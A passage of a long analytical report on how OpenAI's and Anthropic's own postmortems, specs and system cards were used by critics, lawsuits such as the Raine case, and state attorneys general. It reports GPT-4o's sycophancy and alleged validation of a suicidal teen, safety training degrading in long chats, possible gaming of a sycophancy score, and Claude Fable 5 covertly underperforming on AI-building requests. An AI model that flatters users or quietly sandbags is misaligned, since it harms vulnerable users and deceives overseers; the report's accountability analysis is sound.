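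The newspaper's account of the warning is also stronger than OpenAI's. In the long post, OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate the user with over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, because a Slack discussion may not count as a formal flag. But by the employees' account, the team had correctly identified the problem, so "slightly off" is a mild description of the warning.

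The investigation also suggests that the rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI told users it had restored an earlier version "with more balanced responses". That version, GG, dated from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. The GPT-5 system card is consistent with this account, since it says that OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use. Anyone who read only the two posts would have concluded that the flattery began on 24 April and ended within the week.

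The post contains no names, and OpenAI didn't say who had approved the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't say who made the final decision. The post also doesn't include reward weights, test scores for the withdrawn version or examples of its answers.

OpenAI hedges its causal finding throughout, saying that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. That candor is welcome one week after an incident. But OpenAI could later have settled the question by training the same update without the thumbs signal and measuring the difference, an experiment outsiders can't run. The GPT-5 system card, published three months later, describes the company's remedies but does not revisit the cause.

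Four former US government technologists, including a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote the Georgetown brief. They drew up a list of questions from the admissions in OpenAI's posts. They asked who authorized the release, what score would have been too low to launch, how the company verified that its fixes worked, and how it had told the people affected that ChatGPT had been giving them answers which, in the company's words, raised safety concerns. A general blog post reaches few of the people who took advice from the model that weekend. In July 2025 the brief concluded that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. Lawsuits against OpenAI have also drawn on the posts.

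Lambert concluded instead that companies should publish documents like the Model Spec, which he considered more useful than system prompts. He cited Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who has explained that developers write tests first and then look for a prompt that passes them. On this view, the prompt is only the wording that happened to work, and a specification comes closer to describing the tests. The argument fits this incident well because the Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI could not defend the update as a matter of taste, although the Spec would not have helped anyone find the thumbs signal.

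### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

In the long post, OpenAI made several commitments that outsiders could later compare with its conduct. It said it would block a launch over behavior problems, such as those involving deception, reliability or personality. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early, and tell users more about each update.

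**Blocking launches.** OpenAI promised to hold back a model if indirect measurements or testers' impressions raised concerns, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This is hard to verify because blocked launches normally leave no public trace. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do record a quick reaction after a launch. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, when automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content.

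A decision in August 2026 is a better test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for ChatGPT's new default models, reports that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke OpenAI's policies in about 9.9% of its messages in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the difference statistically significant but launched the model anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

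This resembles April 2025, when reassuring results from live users outweighed a warning from elsewhere. In OpenAI's favor, the live experiments this time looked for harmful responses as well as whether users were pleased, the simulated conversations were deliberately extreme, and OpenAI published the bad number. Still, the 2025 commitment was meant for the case where live tests look good and another measurement doesn't. A critic can quote the two documents against each other, and OpenAI would have to argue that its live evidence was better this time.

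OpenAI did follow through on testing for sycophancy, at least at first. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 gave sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length before answering. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

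OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn, so the Georgetown group's question about how the April update would have scored remains unanswered. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. If the same scoring method produced the published results, part of the improvement could reflect GPT-5 learning to score well rather than becoming less sycophantic. The live-traffic result reduces this concern, though the card doesn't explain how OpenAI identified sycophantic answers for either set of results.

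Later disclosures were less exact. When OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in August 2025, it said internal tests had shown no rise in sycophancy but gave no figure. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in responses where it hadn't before. That October, OpenAI published new baseline tests for sensitive conversations, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The August 2026 card continues those tests but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may well still measure sycophancy internally, but the public can no longer follow the score from one default model to the next.

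OpenAI promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so it would be difficult to show that the company broke its word. The closest public match may be in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. But partners testing their own uses of a model differ from ordinary ChatGPT users who volunteer to try a new personality, and ordinary users noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery within a day.

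OpenAI conceded in the long post that it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle. That isn't quite right, since Altman had told his followers on X that the update improved "both intelligence and personality". But the official release note gave very little detail. It described the changes to the model's responses as "subtle" and said they made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes.

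Release notes since then have varied in how specific they are. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that an update cuts down on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which any user can check. In February 2026 it admitted that it had unintentionally shortened the time one of its models spent thinking and had now restored it, though the mistake dated from 10 January. Other notes are as vague as the one from April 2025. In a January 2026 entry headed "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update", for example, OpenAI wrote that the model would be more conversational and better at adapting its tone, but didn't quote any of the prompt.

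OpenAI had also promised to explain known limitations with each incremental update. A June 2025 note on voice mode lists occasional lapses in audio quality and stray sounds resembling advertisements, but the notes on changes to tone and personality generally don't list limitations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in a copy that runs to 18 August 2026, have no entry for the June update to ChatGPT's default model or for its replacement on 6 August. OpenAI announced those elsewhere, so a critic who wants to date a change in behavior has to search several pages.

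OpenAI made more progress on two promises from the short post. Users can now choose among personalities and adjust traits such as warmth. In September 2025, OpenAI also revised the Model Spec, based partly on public input gathered through a process it calls Collective Alignment.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users made the opposite complaint, that the new model was cold, and said they felt they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. These customers had no postmortem or published prompt to cite, but they could cancel their subscriptions, and they got what they asked for faster than any other critics of the model.

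The second removal lasted. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, though business customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April. The company acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some users and said their feedback had shaped the personality of newer models. Its main evidence was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage refers to all ChatGPT users, it is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI had restored the model for paying subscribers and most users could not have chosen it. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would be 800,000 people.

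OpenAI cited low usage when it retired GPT-4o and did not give sycophancy as a reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style, and the warmth its defenders miss is hard to separate from the behavior OpenAI had apologized for. Sycophancy would have been a more contestable reason, and perhaps a more honest one. If OpenAI had argued that GPT-4o was bad for some of its users, those users could have asked for the evidence, but the low-usage argument gave them much less to dispute.

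*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported that the "Keep4o" campaign was still active in October 2026, with users pressing Altman about the model during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API (the service that lets other software use its models), but the company planned to switch off the model's earliest version on 23 October. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), the model will leave the API altogether on 14 January 2027.

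One campaigner, who posts as BlueBeba, has proposed a compromise: OpenAI would release the weights of GPT-4o as an archive but keep the training data and methods private. BlueBeba objects that OpenAI is retiring the model as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release. The proposal also asks OpenAI to adopt a general policy on archiving retired models. The critics of April 2025 could cite a promise OpenAI had already made in the Model Spec, whereas these campaigners are still asking for one.

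## Lawsuits and attorneys general that cite OpenAI's own documents

OpenAI could ignore the bloggers, forum users and former officials who quoted its posts about GPT-4o, but it has to respond to a lawsuit. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide on 11 April. Much of their case rests on documents OpenAI had published.

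### What the Raines' lawyers quote

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. His family's *First Amended Complaint*, written by Edelson PC and dated 22 October 2025, alleges that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods.

The family's lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that "GPT-4o skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" to show that the company built flattery into the model. They don't name the source, but the words match OpenAI's short post of 29 April 2025. The post was about an update that OpenAI began releasing on 24 April, almost two weeks after Adam died, so the admission concerns a version he never used. It may still help the family a little, because Altman's criticism at the time also covered the version from late March,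 which Adam could have used for about two weeks. The family needs other evidence for the months before that.

A later admission fits his case much better. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post saying that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI said only that it had learned this "over time", and the lawyers accept that it may have found out either before it launched GPT-4o or in the months that followed. The date matters because they want to show that OpenAI knew of the danger while Adam was still using the model. They also treat the admission inconsistently, relying on it to prove what OpenAI knew but elsewhere calling it "a distraction" from a change in OpenAI's rules that they consider the real cause.

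The lawyers also use test scores from the GPT-5 system card. On a test about instructions for self-harm, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. The scores are consistent with that but don't prove it, since OpenAI could have run tests it didn't publish.

### Successive rules on self-harm

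The most important documents in the complaint are OpenAI's written rules, which the lawyers compare version by version, much as Willison compared two system prompts.

In guidelines from July 2022, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to answer requests for inappropriate content, which included self-harm, with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the first Model Spec. In conversations about mental health, the model was supposed to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI strengthened "should not" to "never". The lawyers say it also moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to the heading "Take extra care in risky situations".

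The lawyers say OpenAI scrapped a rule against any discussion of suicide because it wanted to keep users talking. TIME quotes some of the same lines from the 2022 and 2024 texts, but those lines support less than the lawyers claim. The 2022 guidelines forbid "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". A teenager who writes that life feels meaningless hasn't asked for such content, so the old rule may not have covered many of Adam's early messages. The complaint is also unclear about what changed and when. The lawyers mostly date the end of the refusal rule to May 2024, but they once date it to February 2025, and elsewhere they say the Model Spec still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests.

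The February 2025 text also included a rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". This may be more useful to the family than the missing rule. If ChatGPT answered Adam as they allege, it violated OpenAI's standard at the time, and they could argue this without proving that the standard was badly written. The lawyers instead argue that the instruction to stay in the conversation undercut the safeguards around it.

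They also describe the rules as ChatGPT's "operating instructions" and say that OpenAI "reprogrammed" the model by changing them, but editing the Spec doesn't retrain the model. To connect the edits with Adam's conversations, the family would probably need OpenAI's training records. So far they have mainly pointed to timing, since his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. He may also have used ChatGPT more because his distress was getting worse.

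### What an admission can prove

American courts usually exclude out-of-court statements as hearsay, but a litigant can use an opponent's own statements against it. A company's blog post can therefore become evidence against the company.

One use of these documents is to prove notice, meaning that the company knew about a risk. California requires manufacturers to warn of dangers they knew about or could have known about given the science of the time. The February 2025 Spec is good evidence of notice because OpenAI wrote in it, before Adam's death, that the assistant might cause harm simply by following a user's instructions, and gave self-harm instructions as an example.

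An admission can also show that a safer design was feasible. The Raines' lawyers point out that OpenAI had used refusals for years, and that ChatGPT still refused to reproduce copyrighted books while it was talking to Adam about suicide.

Lawyers can measure a company's conduct against the standards it publishes. If the company breaks its own rule, a jury can treat the rule as evidence of what reasonable care would have been. The breach doesn't automatically make the company negligent, because its rule may be stricter than the law requires. Under consumer protection law, a false public statement about safety can itself be the violation.

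The complaint contains seven claims. The table shows how the lawyers connect OpenAI's words to the main ones.

| What OpenAI published | What the lawyers want it to prove | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rule, 2022 | A safer design existed, and OpenAI gave it up | Design defect, negligence |
| "Never change or quit the conversation", 2025 | OpenAI chose a dangerous design and didn't tell families | Design defect, failure to warn, unfair competition |
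| Safety training "may degrade", 2025 | The product was less safe than people expect, and OpenAI knew | Design defect, negligence, failure to warn |
| "Overly supportive but disingenuous", 2025 | OpenAI designed the model to win users' trust by flattering them | Design defect |

### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 court response, OpenAI denied causing Adam Raine's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms of use prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm.

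Both sides therefore rely on OpenAI's own documents, the family on the Model Spec and the company on the terms of use it expected a 16-year-old to follow. The 100 referrals suggest that the model often followed the Spec, but they don't rule out the allegation that it also helped him harm himself. A model whose safeguards weaken over a long conversation could easily do both. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems identified 377 of the messages as self-harm content, so the family can argue that OpenAI had notice of the risk to this user as well as the general risk.

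In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the original lawsuit had used selected portions of the chats. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. OpenAI's objection to selective quotation is reasonable, and it also applies to the family's use of OpenAI's own posts.

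The case has not reached a verdict. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that the court had coordinated a number of ChatGPT cases into one California proceeding. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits on 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

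### The suits that followed

In November 2025, OpenAI faced seven more suits in California. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) summarizes the allegation that ChatGPT gave vulnerable users psychologically manipulative and affirming responses, which is close to OpenAI's description of sycophancy. That December, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2025) named GPT-4o itself as the defective product in amended complaints for Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin.

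More cases followed in 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributes a young woman's death to "deliberate design decisions", and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who attempted suicide after talking to GPT-4o. The group and its partners filed four more suits on 14 October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

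These plaintiffs contradict OpenAI's postmortem by using the word "deliberate", since the postmortem described the flattery as unintended. The postmortem helps a plaintiff who only has to prove a defect or carelessness, but it hurts one who wants punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish), which require something worse than a mistake. TIME quotes Jay Edelson, one of the Raines' lawyers, calling the relaxed safeguards an "intentional decision". The Model Spec is more useful to him for that argument than the postmortem, because OpenAI's staff wrote and revised the Spec on purpose.

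### The attorneys general write to the industry

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law and don't need an injured client to bring a case. In a letter dated 9 December 2025, a coalition of Attorneys General (2025) warned companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might break state laws. Judging by the list the Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) published, 42 attorneys general from both parties signed the letter.

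The letter cites OpenAI's long post of 2 May 2025 twice. The first citation supports the claim that giving users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings too much influence can make a model sycophantic. The second supports a sentence saying that "GenAI developers admit" such behavior can raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. In the cited post, OpenAI admitted this about one update to one of its own models, but the attorneys general attributed the admission to developers in general. They told the whole industry to avoid sycophancy, and their definition of it, which mentions "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", also follows OpenAI's wording closely.

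The attorneys general made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. They want companies to submit their models to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review, and to let academics and civil society groups test systems before release and publish the findings without the company's approval. They also want companies to set up recall procedures, separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, and name the executives responsible for sycophantic outputs.

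Other demands would make the voluntary postmortem a routine duty. They call for companies to keep a public log of incidents and corrective measures, with response times such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs. Companies that find sycophantic outputs would also have to publish the specific changes they make to training data, fine-tuning and tests, and directly notify users who were exposed. If OpenAI had met these demands in spring 2025, outsiders would have known much more about what it changed.

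The letter did not compel the companies to accept its demands. The attorneys general asked for replies by email and did not ask the companies to publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell which companies accepted which demands. OpenAI's February update, which came six weeks after the deadline, describes parental controls, a planned feature for alerting a trusted contact, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It does not mention the letter, public incident logs or outside audits.

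The Connecticut Attorney General, William Tong, had said he expected his colleagues to stay active on the issue in the coming year. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more state suits, announced on 14 October by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All nine states except Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska had signed the letter.

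The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. They also use the company's earlier promises against it, including a pledge to spend a larger share of its computing power on safety research, and quote its recent admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state can prove that a safety claim was false more easily than it can prove what caused one person's death, so published promises may matter more in these suits than in *Raine*.

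Matthew Platkin, who helped lead the letter as New Jersey's attorney general, was in private practice by November 2026. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses five AI developers of unfair competition over AI agents that broke into outside computer systems. The plaintiffs are nonprofit groups, so organizations as well as injured users and states are now taking objections to AI behavior to court, though this case isn't about sycophancy.

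### The rule on later repairs

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. If a shop puts a handrail on its stairs after a customer falls, the customer can't offer the handrail as proof that the stairs were unsafe. If the customer could, the shop might not make the repair. The customer can still use the handrail as evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the shop that installing one would have been impossible.

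California's version is narrower. Section 1151 of the state's Evidence Code mentions only negligence and culpable conduct, and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court held that the section doesn't apply to strict liability, where a plaintiff must prove a defect but not carelessness. Because the Raines bring both negligence and strict liability claims in a California court, they could try to use OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence of a defect, but not of negligence.

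In its long post of May 2025, OpenAI promised new tests for sycophancy, which Rule 407 probably covers. But the post's admissions about the missing test and the testers' doubts describe what happened before the repair. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule does not exclude a manufacturer's analysis of an accident, even when the analysis leads to a repair. If other courts apply that reasoning to AI companies, a judge could exclude a postmortem's promises but let the jury read its explanation, which is usually more damaging.

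The date of the injury matters too, because the rule protects only measures a company takes after the harm. OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 came after Adam Raine's death, so the rule could apply to it. If a sycophantic model had harmed someone that July, the same post would be a warning OpenAI had written two months before the injury, and the rule would not apply. The Raines' lawyers avoid the problem by relying on a refusal rule from 2022 as their example of a safer design, since it predates his death.

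### Will companies say less?

One objection to using companies' own documents against them is that it punishes candor. Google's thin explanation of Gemini's images gave critics little to quote, whereas 42 attorneys general cited a fuller explanation from OpenAI. The Raines' lawyers wrote that the timing of OpenAI's August 2025 post "lays bare the company's true mindset". A cautious company lawyer reading that might well advise against publishing the next explanation.

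The court in *Ault* doubted that a mass producer would refuse to improve its product merely because a jury might hear about it, since leaving the danger in place would lead to more injuries and lawsuits. This reasoning is persuasive for repairs but less so for explanations, because OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o without publishing anything.

Silence doesn't protect a company for long, because courts can compel it to hand over internal documents through discovery, and these may be more damaging than the public record. Plaintiffs would ask, for example, for the Slack channel about sycophancy that OpenAI employees described to The New York Times. But discovery helps only plaintiffs whose cases survive the early stages, and they may need a public admission to get that far. Much of what they obtain may remain confidential, especially if the case settles. Staff who worry that a jury will read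 their messages may also write less down.

The law also gives companies a reason to disclose known dangers, because a manufacturer that conceals one is more exposed to a claim of failure to warn. But a blog post that few users see is a poor warning, so the law encourages clear notices inside the product more than detailed postmortems.

OpenAI's publications since the first suit are mixed evidence on whether litigation discourages disclosure. On the day the Raines sued, the company admitted that its safeguards weaken. A year later, with many suits pending, it published unfavorable self-harm figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its admissions about the Hugging Face incident were detailed enough for eight states to use. These disclosures are evidence against the idea that litigation has silenced the company. But it has stopped publishing scores for sycophancy, the behavior at the center of many of these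 suits, and in its February 2026 update it asked readers to "reserve judgment" while the courts work. There are other possible reasons for both, and nobody outside OpenAI can see what its lawyers removed from a draft. So far, the fear that liability will end disclosure looks exaggerated, though liability could plausibly make disclosure vaguer.

One way to reduce the conflict comes from aviation, where US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from use in damages suits, although plaintiffs can still gather the underlying facts. The Board can therefore state a probable cause without deciding who is liable. A similar rule for AI postmortems would make sense only if companies had to publish them and an independent party checked them. Otherwise, a company could put its most damaging admissions in a protected document and leave out whatever it liked.

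## User complaints that drew engineering explanations from Anthropic and OpenAI

Most people who are unhappy with a chatbot complain online rather than sue, and occasionally the company replies with a technical explanation. Anthropic did so in September 2025 and again in April 2026, after users said that Claude had become worse. OpenAI also did so in April 2026, after readers of a public file noticed that the company had instructed its coding tool not to talk about goblins.

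### Three server bugs, August and September 2025

Users often suspect that a model has quietly got worse, but they can rarely prove it. When Claude users complained in August 2024, Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that the company had not changed the model or its "inference pipeline", the machines and software that run it. Willison reproduced his statement. A year later, developers were again sharing examples of bad code on Reddit, X and YouTube. According to The Decoder, some suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had secretly changed the model.

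On 9 September 2025, Anthropic used its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), to acknowledge two bugs and thank users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. On 17 September it published a full explanation, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which added a third bug. All three were in the inference pipeline, so reading Claude's system prompt would not have revealed them.

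The first was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers it was preparing for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

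A small error rate can affect that many people because programmers send a lot of messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one failure. But the failures weren't independent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so some users had repeated problems while their colleagues noticed nothing.

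The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, these servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code. The problem lasted until 28 August for the larger models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

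The third bug was harder to see. Claude assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks from the most likely ones. To find these faster, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. For example, the server might have had to complete "The capital of France is" without "Paris" as an option. A workaround had hidden the fault since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug definitely affected the small model Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Whether it appeared depended on unrelated conditions, so a user who reran a prompt to demonstrate the problem might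 have got a good answer.

Anthropic gave percentages only for the routing error. It acknowledged that its own tests had missed all three bugs and explained why. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores barely changed. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change to the servers.

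Anthropic also denied the users' main theory: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The bugs account for the symptoms users had described, and Anthropic's explanation of one, the compiler fault, included code that outside programmers could inspect. But the denial covers everything Anthropic does with its servers, and only Anthropic has the records needed to check it. Users also had some reason to be suspicious. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledging "capacity and reliability problems" during much of July and August.

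Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems serving users. Mike Hearn, a programmer also quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that the published code only printed results, whereas a proper automated test would flag wrong ones. Hearn also complained that Anthropic's remedy was simply to rely more on evaluations. Seven months later, Anthropic's evaluations again missed problems that its users had noticed.

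### Claude Code in spring 2026

The most detailed complaint about Claude Code in 2026 came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She analyzed 6,852 of the tool's session files, which contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Laurenzo found a change in Claude's behavior between late February and early March, when it went from reading several files before changing anything to editing almost at once. She concluded that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering.

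Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden Claude's reasoning without reducing it. Cherny confirmed that the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning in early March, and said it had notified users with a pop-up. Others wondered whether Claude had got worse at all. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions the theory that people had got used to Claude and begun to notice its flaws.

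On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Dates | Anthropic's reason | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort as the default, instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits made the program look frozen | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
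| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Quicker, cheaper restarts | A bug removed reasoning on every later turn |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | The new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | One evaluation fell by 3% |

The second change affected the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation so the model can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made the program keep clearing it at every turn, leaving only the latest piece. Claude could decide that a file must stay as it is, lose that reasoning a few steps later, and then edit the file. The repeated clearing also stopped the servers from reusing work they had already done, which Anthropic thinks is why some people hit their usage limits unexpectedly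 fast.

For the third change, Anthropic quoted the lines it had added to the system prompt. Claude was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, staff ran line-by-line ablations of the prompt with a wider set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

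Companies seldom publish the wording of a prompt change together with its dates and a measured effect, so this is valuable evidence that a short style instruction can make a model perform worse. The measurement is limited, though, because Anthropic didn't name the evaluation, and "3%" could mean three percentage points or three percent of the earlier score. Anthropic also wrote that the lines had this effect "in combination with other prompt changes", but it didn't quote those changes.

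In a post with the same title as Anthropic's report (2026), Willison rightly took the report as confirmation that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". But the dates of the three changes leave some of the complaints unexplained. The decline Laurenzo reported began in late February, before the first change. Cherny had mentioned another change, from early February, which let the model set how much it reasoned, but Anthropic's report doesn't discuss it. The length limits lasted only four days in April, so they can't explain anything that happened in March. Unlike in 2025, Anthropic gave no figure for how many users or requests each problem had affected.

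Two outside firms tested Claude's code, but they measured different things, and neither result can be compared with Anthropic's 3%. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in the code's quality. Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of its test tasks, only slightly more than the 51% for the much older Opus 4.1.

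According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Reddit users objected that Claude Code was passing tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Anthropic's report doesn't mention this complaint. One user also claimed that the prompt still contained the instructions to be brief after Anthropic announced it had removed them. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but the user quoted the words "short and concise", which differ from the words Anthropic said it had removed, so the user and Anthropic may both be right.

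Another commenter thought it was deceptive to change a system prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and asked Anthropic to at least announce such changes. Anthropic promised to test every change to the Claude Code prompt on each model, release risky changes gradually, and explain product decisions on a new X account, but it did not promise to announce each edit. It also built tools to make prompt changes "easier to review and audit", apparently for its own staff.

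### What counts as degrading a model

Many customers believed that Anthropic was short of computing power and was making Claude think less to save it. Anthropic told Axios that the lower default had nothing to do with capacity, and its April report said, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Yet it had deliberately lowered the default to medium, knowing from its own tests that this setting gave "slightly lower intelligence". Anthropic presumably doesn't regard this as degrading the model, since the model was unchanged and Claude Code users could choose a higher setting. But customers who never changed the setting still got worse work, and in mid-April Nolan reported that people paying for the Pro version of the desktop app couldn't change it.

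Anthropic's motive is hard to establish even with the report. Anthropic said it cleared old reasoning to make restarts faster and lower costs for users. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that speed was "a convenient excuse" for cutting Anthropic's own costs. But less reasoning shortens the user's wait, uses up the user's allowance more slowly and reduces the work for Anthropic's servers, so the decision would make sense under either motive. Only internal records could show which motive led to it.

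The broad wording of the denial caused trouble within two months. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in the system card that the model would become less effective at certain requests related to building highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model did this without telling the user. Researchers called it "secret sabotage", and Anthropic backed down, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The limits don't contradict the 2025 denial, which concerned demand and server load, but they are very hard to reconcile with "never intentionally degrade". Critics could raise this objection because Anthropic itself had disclosed the limits.

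### The goblins in Codex

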